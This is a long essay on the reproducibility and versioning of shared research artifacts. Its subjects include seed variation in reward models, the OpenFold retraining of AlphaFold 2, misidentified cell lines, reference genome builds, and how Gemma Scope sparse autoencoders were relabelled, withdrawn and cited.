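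### Reward models that differ only in seed

Training a reward model again with the same recipe and base model still produces a different reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured this more thoroughly than most. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. For each of three tasks, they then trained every copy as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

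On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Increasing model size did not remove the disagreement.

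The reward models disagreed more after reinforcement learning, because the policy had moved toward responses that its own reward model happened to score highly. Reward models from the same pretraining run also gave overly high scores to the responses the others selected. Their errors were similar, so they were poor checks on one another. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had earlier combined reward models that all started from one pretrained model. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving got negative results and suspected that the common starting point was the cause.

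In a smaller experiment, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten final layers, each with only about 2,000 parameters, on top of one frozen Gemma 2B model, using the same preference data. The gap in score between the accepted and rejected responses still varied substantially across the ten, so their scores did not differ merely by a constant. This does not establish how often the ten would disagree about which response is better, because gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 favour the same response.

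Averaging several reward models helps, especially if they come from different pretraining runs, but it does not remove errors that all of them share. In the Google experiments, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. No reward model in the ensemble scored these outputs low enough to prevent them.

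This is a problem for anyone who wants to confirm a result with a second public reward model. If both were built on the same base model, as many of the leading ones in Skywork's survey were, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Eisenstein and colleagues published T5 checkpoints pretrained with different seeds, which allow a more independent test and would take the most compute to reproduce. T5 is an old model, though, and no current open release appears to offer the same range of pretraining seeds.

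### Comparing methods with an imperfect judge

There is a good argument for using a common judge despite all this. Suppose a researcher compares two methods, A and B, whose true average qualities are $q_A$ and $q_B$, and the judge overrates them by $e_A$ and $e_B$. The measured difference is

$$(q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

If a reward model makes the same error in scoring two systems, the error cancels when their scores are compared. A mediocre reward model that every team uses can therefore give a fairer comparison than two excellent ones that different teams keep private.

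The argument works well for Aouad and colleagues, who used the same policy, prompts and judge throughout and varied the amount of preference data. If the judge had a general bias toward long answers, for example, it would affect every point on their curve. The bias could still distort the result if proxies trained on more data also learned to exploit it.

Comparisons between model families are riskier. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. If a Llama policy and a Qwen policy have true scores of 0.20 and 0.30, a Llama-based judge that overrates the Llama policy by 0.15 would put the weaker policy ahead by 0.05. Adding a judge from another family is an easy way to check for this bias.

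### What recent papers document

By 2026, Skywork's data had become a common starting point for reward models of quite different designs. *CE-RM* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its evaluation criteria. It reports that the team started with version 0.2 of the data and reduced it to about 29,000 pairs. They had a small Qwen model judge each pair several times and kept the pairs it got right at most 60% of the time. Skywork did nearly the opposite with adversarial safety pairs, keeping those that an earlier model already got right. Two reward models whose papers cite the same dataset can therefore have been trained on very different parts of it.

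*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also specifies version 0.2. Its tables list the training data by source and omit RewardBench and several other benchmarks released before its base models, because those models might have been trained on them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names "Skywork Reward Preference 80K" without a version in its description of the experiments, yet its evaluation includes RewardBench, the test for which the version matters most.

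Company releases describe more of the process but are harder to reproduce. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that about 50,000 of its 82,000 preference pairs come from two public datasets with human annotations. For much of the rest, the developers got a strong model to write bad responses, for example by giving it a slightly different question, and paired them with good responses from a weaker model. Other researchers could try the method from this description, but they couldn't recreate the same pairs.

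For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues list more than 40 public sources with their licences, the language models that labelled the data, and the prompts given to those models. They also explain that human annotators could use aids such as a search engine or a language model that runs code, as long as they made the final judgment themselves. An outside team would still have to hire its own annotators and replace the internal validation set that Skywork used as a check after each of the eight rounds.

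## Shared models and materials in other sciences

Anyone who wants to retrain a Gemma Scope SAE has the weights and part of the recipe but not the training text. Biologists were in a similar position in 2021, when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, and a group of them later rebuilt the missing parts. Biologists also have decades of experience with shared materials, including faulty ones that spread through many laboratories.

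### AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind published the weights and the code for making predictions, and other researchers soon built tools on them. DeepMind did not publish the training code or the most expensive part of the training data, so outsiders could not study how the model learned or retrain it for a new task. DeepMind itself was able to retrain the model on complexes of several proteins to make AlphaFold-Multimer.

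In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) reported training the same model from scratch. Stella Biderman of the Pythia team was a co-author.

| Part | Publicly available beforehand | What the OpenFold team did |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction code and weights | Both | Rewrote the code so that each program can use the other's weights |
| Training code | A written description | Wrote its own |
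| Experimental structures | The Protein Data Bank | Used about 132,000 |
| Alignments of related proteins | A written description | Computed about 16 million |
| Predicted structures for extra training | A written description | Made about 270,000 with DeepMind's weights |

An alignment lists related proteins in rows, with matching amino acids in the same column. If two columns tend to change together during evolution, those two positions probably touch in the folded protein. A single alignment can take several hours to compute. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) report that the full *OpenProteinSet* collection took more than four million hours of computation.

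DeepMind's published description was not always enough to reproduce its work. AlphaFold 2 trained partly on predictions that an earlier version of itself had made for a selected set of alignments. The OpenFold team applied the published selection rules to the same database but got 270,262 alignments, where DeepMind had reported 355,993. They suspect the difference comes from the first filtering step, which the AlphaFold 2 paper describes ambiguously. They also could not afford to train an earlier version just for the predictions, so they made them with DeepMind's finished weights.

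The main training run took about 50,000 GPU hours on 44 Nvidia A100 processors, or nearly seven weeks if all of them ran continuously. On a 0-to-1 measure of local accuracy, the new model scored 0.911 on recent protein structures and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.913. The reproduction is not fully independent, because some of the training examples were AlphaFold 2 predictions. But the team also trained 15 models for a much shorter time on experimental structures alone, and those averaged 0.866, so AlphaFold 2's predictions can't account for most of the accuracy.

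### What the team learned by retraining

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU hours, 3% of the total. This made it practical to train many more models briefly and vary the training data.

A model trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the experimental training data, passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps. The model trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Even with only 1,000 chains, a model reached 0.64, slightly above the median score of the first AlphaFold in the 2018 round of the field's main competition. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that models trained so briefly miss rarer structural elements. Each small training set also included alignments, which contain a lot of information about structure, so the result may not apply to problems without them.

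The team then left nearly all examples of some kinds of structure out of the training data. Many proteins contain both helices and flat sheets. Models trained almost entirely on one of these still scored above 0.7 on proteins with both, though their training sets included a few examples of the other.

Checkpoints from the main run showed that the model learned short fragments before whole proteins, and helices before sheets. By step 1,000 it predicted ten-amino-acid fragments fairly well, averaging over 50 out of 100 on another accuracy measure, while whole proteins scored below 10. Researchers could not have learned any of this from DeepMind's final weights.

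Retraining also showed how easily a run can stall. In some runs, accuracy stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 for thousands of steps before jumping past 0.8. Outside developers who used the code saw the same stalls. Ahdritz and colleagues found a remedy, but could not determine whether the cause was a mistake in their code or a property of AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2's main loss measures how far the predicted structure is from the true one, and in 90% of training batches the program caps it. When an error is above the cap, as many are early in training, a small improvement does not change the loss, so the model learns nothing from it. The team instead applied the cap to each protein independently, with the same 90% probability. A batch of 132 proteins then has about 13 uncapped on average, whereas before, nine out of ten batches had none. All 15 runs with this change converged quickly, compared with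 two out of five without it.

DeepMind may have had the same problem. Its published weights come from a run that worked, so they don't show how many other runs failed.

OpenFold's training data also helped researchers study proteins that switch between two quite different folds. They wanted to know whether AlphaFold 2 predicted both folds because it had learned them from examples, but DeepMind had not released a list of its training structures. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* used OpenFold's list instead, and every structure in the study's dataset was on it. AlphaFold 2 is therefore likely, though not certain, to have trained on them too.

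Another group tested this more directly by retraining the model on data without the alternative shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that the retrained model correctly predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly where the change was small to moderate, but systematically failed on fold-switching proteins. Another retraining was therefore needed to find the limits of the generalization that Ahdritz and colleagues found.

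Gemma Scope has had a similar history so far. Outsiders used the weights heavily from the start, but questions about training could be answered only by someone with the money to train another model. An equivalent of OpenFold for Gemma Scope would be harder to make, because protein structures are public and Google's training text is not. Its success would also be harder to judge. Experiments can determine a protein's shape, so a retrained model that predicts shapes equally well will do for most purposes, whereas a retrained SAE could match the original's reconstruction error and still lack the latent that a paper is about.

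### Kipoi and the Caffe Model Zoo

The OpenFold team spent years on one model, while Kipoi had the more modest aim of getting thousands of models to run on other people's computers. *The Kipoi repository accelerates community exchange and reuse of predictive models* (Avsec, Kreuzhuber and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of more than 2,000 trained models from 22 genomics studies. Many predict from a DNA sequence where a certain protein will bind or how a cell will process a gene. Previously, researchers had to look for such models in code repositories, article supplements and authors' web pages.

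Computer vision had an earlier collection, the Caffe Model Zoo, where users of the Caffe software exchanged trained networks. *Caffe* (2014) lists reference models that came with the software for academic and non-commercial use, including the image classifier AlexNet. Since everyone in the Model Zoo used Caffe, the models already had a common format. Genomics groups used many frameworks and data file types, so Kipoi had to supply a common interface.

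Each Kipoi model comes with a description of its inputs, outputs and required software, and a data-loader, a program that converts standard genomics files into the numbers the model expects. The same three commands install and run any model in the collection. Avsec and colleagues used them to compare five models for predicting protein binding, four of which the original researchers had trained. Without the common interface, they would have had to install each model's software separately and convert its inputs and outputs by hand.

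They also make a good argument for sharing trained models instead of only predictions or code. A table of predictions can't cover every possible DNA variant because there are far too many to list. Training code works for any input, but the user needs the data and computing power to run it. A trained model avoids both problems, and users can adapt it to a related task. In one of their tests, starting from an existing model cut training time from more than a day to seven hours on average and improved accuracy.

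Slides from a 2019 talk on Kipoi describe its automated test, which installs a fresh software environment, runs example data through the loader and the model, and checks that the predictions match stored ones. The test ran whenever someone proposed a change, and every night for all groups of models.

Keeping the models working took steady effort. The release notes from Kipoi (2021) list several repairs to the testing system and new tests that use containers, which are snapshots of a complete working installation. According to the project's page on containers, they are needed because software packages change constantly, so a model that installs today may fail to install later even if nobody has changed it.

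The Kipoi team has since archived its repositories and ended active maintenance, saying in an undated announcement that newer platforms meet current needs better. EMBL-EBI cites Kipoi as an inspiration for *BioAIrepo*, its newer repository for the life sciences. Kipoi's model parameters should remain available because the team stored them on Zenodo and Figshare, archives meant for long-term access. But without the nightly tests, users will have to check for themselves which models still run.

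A test like Kipoi's would suit SAEs well. A publisher could store a few raw activations with the correct latent values for each. Someone whose code normalized activations twice, or subtracted the decoder bias twice, would see the mismatch immediately, without loading the language model. For Pythia, stored predictions from the original run could have revealed that one repository had the same weights at every checkpoint.

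The test would not have caught the Pythia model that EleutherAI apparently trained on the wrong version of the Pile. That model gives the same outputs every time, so it would pass the test every night even though it was mislabeled.

### Misidentified cell lines

Biologists have had trouble with mislabeled cell lines since at least the 1960s. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing and share. One of the first, HeLa, came in 1951 from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, a patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. In 1967, Stanley Gartler published evidence that they had replaced 18 supposedly different cell lines. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* recounts that Gartler met disbelief and resentment, as did Walter Nelson-Rees, who later found more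 than 40 contaminated cultures.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to count the papers affected. They started with 451 misidentified cell lines with no known authentic stock, and searched for papers that named one of them or cited the paper that introduced it. They found 32,755 papers, which together had more than 500,000 citations. Up to a tenth of these papers may not belong on the list, but the search also missed papers that mention a cell line only in the full text. In some of the papers the mistake probably makes little difference, for example if the researchers could have used any type of human cell.

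In others it matters a great deal. The prostate cancer cell line ALVA-31 was introduced as new in 1993, but in 2001 it turned out to be identical to an existing line, PC-3. To check that its results did not depend on the type of cell, one group repeated an ALVA-31 experiment with other prostate cancer lines, including PC-3, and so was partly comparing the cells with themselves. Someone studying deduplication with the two 2.8B Pythia models may have done the same.

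Exposing a misidentified cell line does not stop people from using it. Horbach and Halffman found 22 papers that referred to ALVA-31 after 2001. Twenty of them used the cells, and only two of the 22 mentioned the mistake. The latest papers to use the line came out in 2016, fifteen years after the discovery.

The International Cell Line Authentication Committee keeps a public register of misidentified cell lines. Weiskirchen (2026), in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*, reports that it now lists 608 cell lines, of which 145 are really HeLa. For 560 of the 608, there is no known authentic stock.

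Laboratories can check the identity of their own cells by short tandem repeat profiling. At certain places in the genome, a short piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. The laboratory counts the repeats at several of these places and compares the counts with a reference profile for the line. The method has been available since 2001, but many laboratories do not use it routinely. *Cell line authentication* reports on 747 manuscripts that a journal checked over three years. About 65% arrived without valid authentication documents, and 216 of the 4,138 cell lines, or 5.2%, were misidentified.

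A warning seems to work better when researchers cannot easily miss it. Some journals ask authors to cite each cell line by a standard identifier (RRID), which they look up in a database that prominently flags problematic lines. *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs* reports fewer such lines in papers with these identifiers. This is only a correlation, and authors who use identifiers may be more careful anyway. Still, the idea is easy to copy. The warning about Pythia's missing end-of-document tokens is now in a discussion thread, and it would probably reach far more users on the model's download page.

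Model weights are much easier to authenticate than cells, which mutate as they grow and whose stocks can mix. Files do not have these problems. Anyone with a copy of Gemma Scope, for example, can compute its checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and confirm within seconds that it is identical to the publisher's copy.

Horbach and Halffman write that misidentification of cells commonly happens at the source, before the first laboratory sends them out. A checksum can't detect this kind of error in a model, because every copy of the mislabelled Pythia model matches the original. Finding the error requires testing what the weights contain. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this for training data with a correlation test, much as a genetic profile does for cells. Nobody had run the test on that model before.

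Exact copying also gives every user the same defects. A laboratory with a contaminated culture can sometimes get a clean one from a colleague, but everyone who downloads the layer 3 SAE from Gemma Scope gets a latent 6510 that misses "short". But once someone finds such a defect, researchers can work out exactly which results it affects, provided the papers specify the files they used.

### Addgene

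Most of the trouble with cell lines came from laboratories passing them on informally. A central repository can check materials before it sends them out. The non-profit Addgene does this for plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use to put genes into cells.

Plasmids take skill and time to make, and they are easy to lose. *DNASU plasmid and PSI:Biology-Materials repositories* says that they often end up forgotten at the back of a freezer, known only to a student or postdoc who has since left. A laboratory deposits a plasmid once with Addgene, a similar repository, which checks it, stores it and charges other laboratories for each copy it sends.

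By 2014 Addgene had over 40,000 plasmids and was sending out more than 2,000 a week, according to its own account in *Addgene*. As distribution grew, it could hire more staff for quality control and support. In a 2015 interview, *Accelerating research through reagent repositories*, Joanne Kamens of Addgene said that it did not depend on grants or universities. It answered more than 4,500 emails and 1,000 phone calls a month. Most were about logistics, but hundreds were requests for technical help, such as which plasmid to choose or why a test result looked odd.

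Nobody does quite the same job for AI artifacts. Hugging Face hosts Pythia, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but the teams that uploaded the files are responsible for their correctness. Users who get strange results, as ShayanShamsi did with the SAE labelled 68, depend on someone from the team noticing a forum post. An independent curator could run standard checks on each upload and answer questions after the original team has moved on.

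Addgene's way of paying for this would be hard to copy. Someone has to prepare and ship each plasmid a laboratory orders, so a fee seems natural. Downloading an SAE costs almost nothing, and under an open licence anyone can host a free copy elsewhere. The checking would still cost money, but few people would pay a download fee to cover it.

### The human reference genome

Laboratories can replace a plasmid with a better one without much disruption, since each orders its own. The human reference genome is harder to change because so many databases and papers use it to specify positions. Geneticists report a mutation's location as a chromosome and a position number, which is meaningful only for a particular edition of the reference.

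The Genome Reference Consortium, which maintains the reference, calls these editions builds. Corrections in a new build can shift the numbering. If the consortium adds 100 missing letters at position 1,000 of a chromosome, every later letter moves up by 100, so the letter at position 5,000 moves to position 5,100. Between builds, the consortium therefore publishes patches, which are separate pieces of sequence attached to the main one that leave the chromosome positions unchanged.

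*The Ensembl gene annotation system* distinguishes two kinds of patch. Fix patches correct errors and become part of the main sequence in the next build, while novel patches add alternative versions of a region and remain separate. One fix patch corrected ABO, the gene that determines blood type. *The Vertebrate Genome Annotation browser 10 years on* explains that the GRCh37 build had joined pieces of two different versions of the gene, so the combined gene did not code for a protein. The patch supplied a working copy without moving any other gene.

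By June 2013, GRCh37 had 204 patches covering about 3% of the chromosomes, enough to justify a new build under the consortium's rules. GRCh38 followed that December and resolved more than 1,000 reported problems. *Evaluation of GRCh38 and de novo haploid genome assemblies* found that about 75 million letters of GRCh38, or 2.3%, had no counterpart in GRCh37, but only 0.17% of GRCh37 had no counterpart in GRCh38. Software can therefore convert nearly all old positions automatically.

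Even so, switching to a new reference genome takes a lot of work. A new build of the mouse genome came out in 2020, the first in eight years. To adopt it, the curators of *Mouse Genome Informatics* had to update the positions of genes and variants throughout their database, including positions that earlier curators had typed into free-text notes.

*UCSC Genome Browser enters 20th year* reported in 2019 that the consortium had indefinitely postponed GRCh39, the next major version of the human reference genome. Patches to GRCh38 continued, and *Taming the reference genome jungle* dates the most recent one, the fourteenth, to February 2022. The same paper compared nine GRCh38 releases and found that each newer one contained everything in the older ones, so someone who used an early release can switch to a later one without losing anything.

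Latent numbers in an SAE suite work like positions in the genome, and retraining an SAE is like issuing a new genome build. Conversion between SAE versions would be far less complete than between genome builds, because most of the latents that Paulo and Belrose compared had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed. Researchers could not transfer most findings about individual latents to the new version, which is a strong reason to keep old SAEs online when better ones come out.

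A publisher could in principle patch an SAE by adding latents at the end of the dictionary, so that the existing latents keep their numbers. With a JumpReLU SAE, the old latents would also fire exactly as before, but with TopK a new latent could push an old one out of the top 50 and change earlier results. The reconstruction would change in either case. Adding a latent would not fix one that absorption has damaged, so the publisher would have to tell users to switch to a replacement.

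The comparison with the genome is weakest on how long the reference stays useful. Human DNA will be practically the same in twenty years, so every correction to the reference will still be useful. An SAE or transcoder is tied to one language model, and developers replace those quickly. Google DeepMind released its first suite for Gemma 2 and its second, 17 months later, for Gemma 3. The Llama Scope team moved on to a Qwen model. A careful system of builds and patches for Gemma 2 would have had little time to be useful.

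Researchers do keep studying some language models for much longer. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and Gerasimov and colleagues were still training SAEs on it in 2026. It is small and takes little compute to run, and researchers already know a good deal about how it works. A reference suite for a model like that could be worth the effort of maintaining, though it is hard to predict which models will last.

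## How released suites are corrected, renamed and cited

A revision does for an SAE what a build does for the reference genome, but users can load an SAE without specifying one.

Hugging Face keeps each suite in a repository managed by Git, a version-control program. Every change creates a commit, a snapshot of all the files, identified by a hash computed from its contents and history. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work, so it moves whenever someone adds a commit to that line. The default branch is usually called main. A tag also names a commit, but it normally stays on the same one unless the owner moves it.

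Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the commit contains a short text pointer with the file's SHA256 checksum. For example, the pointer for jacobcd52's 269 MB *gemma2-gsae / sae_weights.safetensors* is 134 bytes. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, the pointer and the commit hash.

Suppose a script contains this line, with an invented repository:

`hf_hub_download("some-lab/saes", "layer_12/params.npz")`

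In March, `main` is at commit 3f2a, and the script downloads the weights stored there. In April the laboratory replaces the file, which moves `main` to commit 9c41. In May the same script downloads the new weights, and neither run produces an error. With `revision="3f2a..."` added, using the full hash, the script downloads the March file in either month.

The revision is an optional argument in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, and many scripts leave it out. But the program stores downloads in folders named after the commit, so people who forgot to record the revision can often find it on their computer if they haven't cleared the folder.

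A branch name also works as a revision, but the weights on a branch can change. EleutherAI stores each Pythia checkpoint on its own branch, such as "step1000". A paper that gives this name identifies the training step, but if EleutherAI later repairs the files on that branch, readers will load different files from the ones used in the paper.

### SAELens as a registry

Many users of Gemma Scope load its SAEs by name rather than by file path. The sample code on the card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository of residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, uses SAELens to load "layer_0/width_16k/canonical". SAELens looks up this name in a registry file included with the library, downloads the weights from the matching folder, and converts them to its own format. The result therefore depends on both the SAELens version and the repository revision.

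The registry itself has had errors. Safety's *Sae-lens* lists corrected Gemma 2 paths in version 3.14.0, which added Gemma Scope, and a later set of notes from Safety includes a fix for the width of the larger Llama Scope SAEs. According to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), version 6.12.3 also fixed how the library converts its own older TopK SAEs when loading them. Two people could load the same TopK weights, one before that fix and one after, and get different results.

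For this repository, Google defines the canonical SAE as the one with an average L0 closest to 100. At layer 11, Google released SAEs with about 16,000 latents and average L0s of 22, 41, 80, 168 and 393, so the canonical one has an L0 of 80. At layer 12, the SAEs with 262,000 latents have L0s of 11, 21, 36, 67, 121 and 243, so the canonical one has an L0 of 121. One canonical SAE can therefore use about 50% more latents per token, on average, than another.

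The rule could also select another SAE if Google added one with an L0 of 98, while SAELens would keep loading the old one until someone edited the registry. Google deals with this by linking to the registry file as it stood on 22 October 2024, at commit a470460. But the sample code on the same card installs the latest version of SAELens and its registry. Readers who want the SAE that the card defines can check that the installed registry matches the linked one.

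"Canonical" apparently doesn't mean "L0 closest to 100" for the transcoders, as it does for the SAEs. sjgerstner reported in *Variation of average L0 across layers* that the canonical transcoder at each layer was the one with the lowest L0, which ranged from 95 at layer 6 to 5 at layer 11. A transcoder with an L0 of 5 would be the closest to 100 only if the next one were above 195. A comparison of canonical SAEs with canonical transcoders at layer 11 might therefore pair a moderately sparse dictionary with an extremely sparse one.

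Citing the folder is safer. Neuronpedia's page for a layer 7 SAE, *7-GEMMASCOPE-RES-65K*, gives the whole path, ending in "average_l0_107". The path identifies the SAE unambiguously, but it contains no commit, so it would stay the same if Google replaced the file.

### The warning on the 2B repository

Google warns of "small labelling issues" at the top of the card for the 2B repository and says that some SAEs appear twice. ArthurConmyGDM, the Google researcher listed as the contact, added the warning in *Update README.md*. That page is undated, but it is number 3, which places it between the removal of a duplicate and an addition from about August 2024. The warning probably went up within weeks of the release.

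Google doesn't list the affected SAEs, but older versions of the repository contain some likely ones. At layer 22, Google had folders labelled both 116 and 117 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Layer 11 had SAEs labelled 79 and 80 until a Hugging Face employee deleted the one labelled 79. The labels in each pair differ by one, which suggests that Google measured the same SAE twice on different text and uploaded it under both values.

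The repository also had folders named "canonical", which probably held duplicates of SAEs already stored under their L0. Google deleted these folders in about September 2024. The warning stayed on the card, so either some duplicates remained or nobody updated the card.

A duplicate does little harm unless someone counts the two copies as separate SAEs. A wrong label could matter more, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used the SAE with L0 closest to 100 at every layer, and a badly mislabelled file could have put the wrong SAE into the study. Users can check a label by measuring L0 on a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, excluding start tokens. For an SAE labelled 71, a result of 68 is fine, but 140 would be a concern.

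Google may also have repaired some files. At about the time it deleted the canonical folders, it uploaded single weight files for an SAE labelled 62 at layer 22 and one labelled 272 at layer 23. The layer 22 folder had existed since August. Google gave no reason in the commit messages, and it could have been restoring a missing file or replacing a wrong one. Comparing the SHA256 hashes in the two revisions would show whether the layer 22 weights changed. People who used the canonical SAEs were probably unaffected, because those were the ones labelled closest to 100. Layer 22 had an SAE labelled 116, which is closer than 62, and 272 is far from 100.

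Anyone who published on this repository in August 2024 has no list to check their SAEs against, so they would have to go through more than 200 commits, most with automatic messages such as "Add files using upload-large-folder tool".

### SAEs that Google withdrew

Google handled a mistake in the 9B repository differently. Some of the SAEs there were trained with a learning rate other than the paper's $7 \times 10^{-5}$. In December 2024, Aric proposed removing one of them in *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427*, then closed the proposal and made a broader one. The commit message in Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* describes a clean-up of the feature splitting suite, the set of SAEs in many sizes at one layer, and adds the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ for the residual-stream SAEs, which is useful to anyone who wants to retrain one.

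In *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, a discussion opened by Aric, the team weighed how the deletion would affect users. Aric argued that the impact would be very small because the deletion affected only the feature splitting suite. One participant wanted SAELens to display an error that explained the deletion and gave the commit hash for loading the old files. Another replied that the SAEs were never meant to be released. The first then noted that people might be using them, and that users who hadn't updated SAELens wouldn't see an error added to the newest version. The team merged the change without waiting for the error message.

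That is probably right about the number of users, but anyone who used those SAEs to compare dictionary sizes may have measured the effects of size and learning rate together, a problem the first version of Pythia also had. The folder names gave the width and L0 but not the learning rate, so users could not easily have noticed.

Deleting a file doesn't remove it from earlier commits. Hugging Face lists the merge as f9b6898, so a researcher who needs a withdrawn SAE can try the commit just before it. The participant who proposed the error message had already posted such a hash on Slack. The link's timestamp is 11 September 2024, close to the deletion of the canonical folders, so the post may have been about those. Few people will find the post unless they are in the workspace and remember it.

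### Four correction policies

Publishers who find a defect usually do one of four things, apart from withdrawing the files.

| Policy | Example | Who learns of the defect | What happens to published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite, and keep the old version under another name | Pythia | People who read the changelog | Old scripts load new weights; reruns need the old name or commit |
| Warn without repair | Gemma Scope's 2B card | People who open the card | Reruns still work, but nobody can tell which results to recheck |
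| Issue a numbered correction | Skywork's preference data, version 0.2 | People who notice the new number | Both versions can be rerun and compared, if papers give the number |
| Leave the old suite and train a successor | Gemma Scope 2, Matryoshka SAEs | People who read about the successor | Reruns still work, but findings about single latents don't carry over |

Overwriting is the worst of these for published work because it changes what an old script does without warning. Its one advantage is that newcomers get the better version without having to know about the problem. A publisher can get most of that advantage by recommending the new version at the top of the old card and leaving the old files unchanged.

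A numbered correction suits mistakes in labels, documentation and data. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar for SAEBench when they changed some of the training code, standardised the settings and trained a new set of SAEs. Neuronpedia shows the results from December 2024 and January 2025 as separate releases, so readers can see which set a score belongs to. Numbering works only if papers record the number, and some papers that used Skywork's data did not.

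Only retraining can remove a defect like feature absorption, so the honest choice is to release a successor under a new name. The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 have their own release names in SAELens, such as "gemma-2-2b-res-snap-matryoshka-dc" in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, so nobody will load one by accident in place of a Gemma Scope SAE. But users of the old suite won't be directed to the new one unless the old suite's card mentions it.

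Withdrawing a file alerts everyone who tries to load it, which none of the four does. But a plain "file not found" error doesn't explain why the file is gone, and users may think they mistyped the name. With the error message proposed for the 9B SAEs, they would learn the reason and could still repeat an old result.

### Citations and notices

Authors can do a good deal on their own by citing each SAE completely, with the repository, the full commit hash, the path to the file, and the version of the loading library. Adding the file's SHA256 takes 64 more characters and protects against the repository moving or disappearing, which the commit hash can't do. A reader who finds a copy on another site can use the SHA256 to confirm that it is the same file. Llama Scope's card has moved to another account, and SAELens changed the address of its own repository in October 2025.

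When a link points to a file on a branch that may change, a checksum lets readers detect later edits. The record in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* links to a settings file on the main branch of another repository and gives the SHA256 of the settings it used. If someone edits that file, readers would still need the commit to recover the original.

Persistent identifiers such as DOIs help when an address changes, because the owner can redirect them, but they don't necessarily keep the contents the same. Zenodo, for instance, gives each version of a deposit its own DOI and gives the whole series another, which leads to the newest version. If a paper cites the series DOI, readers may get a newer version than the one the paper used, just as they may when a script loads from main.

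All of these identify the file, but readers still have to find out for themselves whether anything is wrong with it. A public defect list could be a short text file in the repository, with one line per defect giving the affected paths, the first bad commit, the first good one, and the symptoms. An entry for the 9B clean-up would name the withdrawn SAEs and commit f9b6898. The person making the correction knows all this at the time and could write it down in minutes, whereas an outsider may need days to reconstruct it from the commits.

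Notifying users is harder. Addgene ships each plasmid to a known laboratory, so it can contact the recipients of a faulty one. Hugging Face doesn't even count downloads for Gemma Scope's 2B repository. Google could require people to register before downloading the SAEs, as it does for the Gemma models, but this would inconvenience everyone in order to reach the few who need a warning.

The loading software is a better place for notices. SAELens could list known defects in its registry and print a warning whenever someone loads an affected SAE. The same notice could appear on the SAE's Neuronpedia page, since Neuronpedia and SAELens belong to the same organisation, Decode. People with an old copy of the library would miss new warnings unless SAELens kept the list of defects separate from the registry and fetched it from the internet each time. This would keep the warnings current without changing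 the weights. People who download the files directly would still have to read the card.

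## Whether downloading artifacts costs researchers the skill of training them

Someone has to notice that an SAE is faulty before a warning can go in SAELens or on a model card. People who have trained SAEs are more likely to notice, because they have seen runs go wrong and know which good-looking numbers to distrust. Published suites mostly contain runs that their makers thought good enough to release, so someone who has only downloaded SAEs has seen few bad ones. Similarly, someone who has never trained a reward model may not think to ask who labelled the preference pairs. If downloading replaces training nearly everywhere, fewer people will learn to spot faults, and the know-how will stay with a few teams that may move on to other work. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its basic SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

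On the other hand, researchers specialise all the time. Biologists order plasmids, and few people who train language models could design the processors they use. A researcher who downloads a sparse autoencoder can study the language model instead of spending weeks tuning a sparsity penalty. Some defects can also be found without experience of training, since pietrolesci noticed the missing end-of-document tokens in Pythia's data by looking at a small sample.

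Downloads may also bring in people who would otherwise never have worked with an SAE. Suppose 10 of 20 SAE papers in one year come from groups that trained their own, and a few years later 20 of 100 do. The share would have fallen from a half to a fifth, but twice as many papers would come from people who know how to train one.

The disagreement is largely about whether people can check an artifact without knowing how to make it. Sociologists have studied how this kind of know-how spreads in physics and molecular biology, and their findings give some support to each side.

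### Learning to build a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser works at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge through gas usually collapses into an arc, by using pulses too short for an arc to form. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't.

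Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, using sources that included preprints and internal reports. They succeeded only after visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

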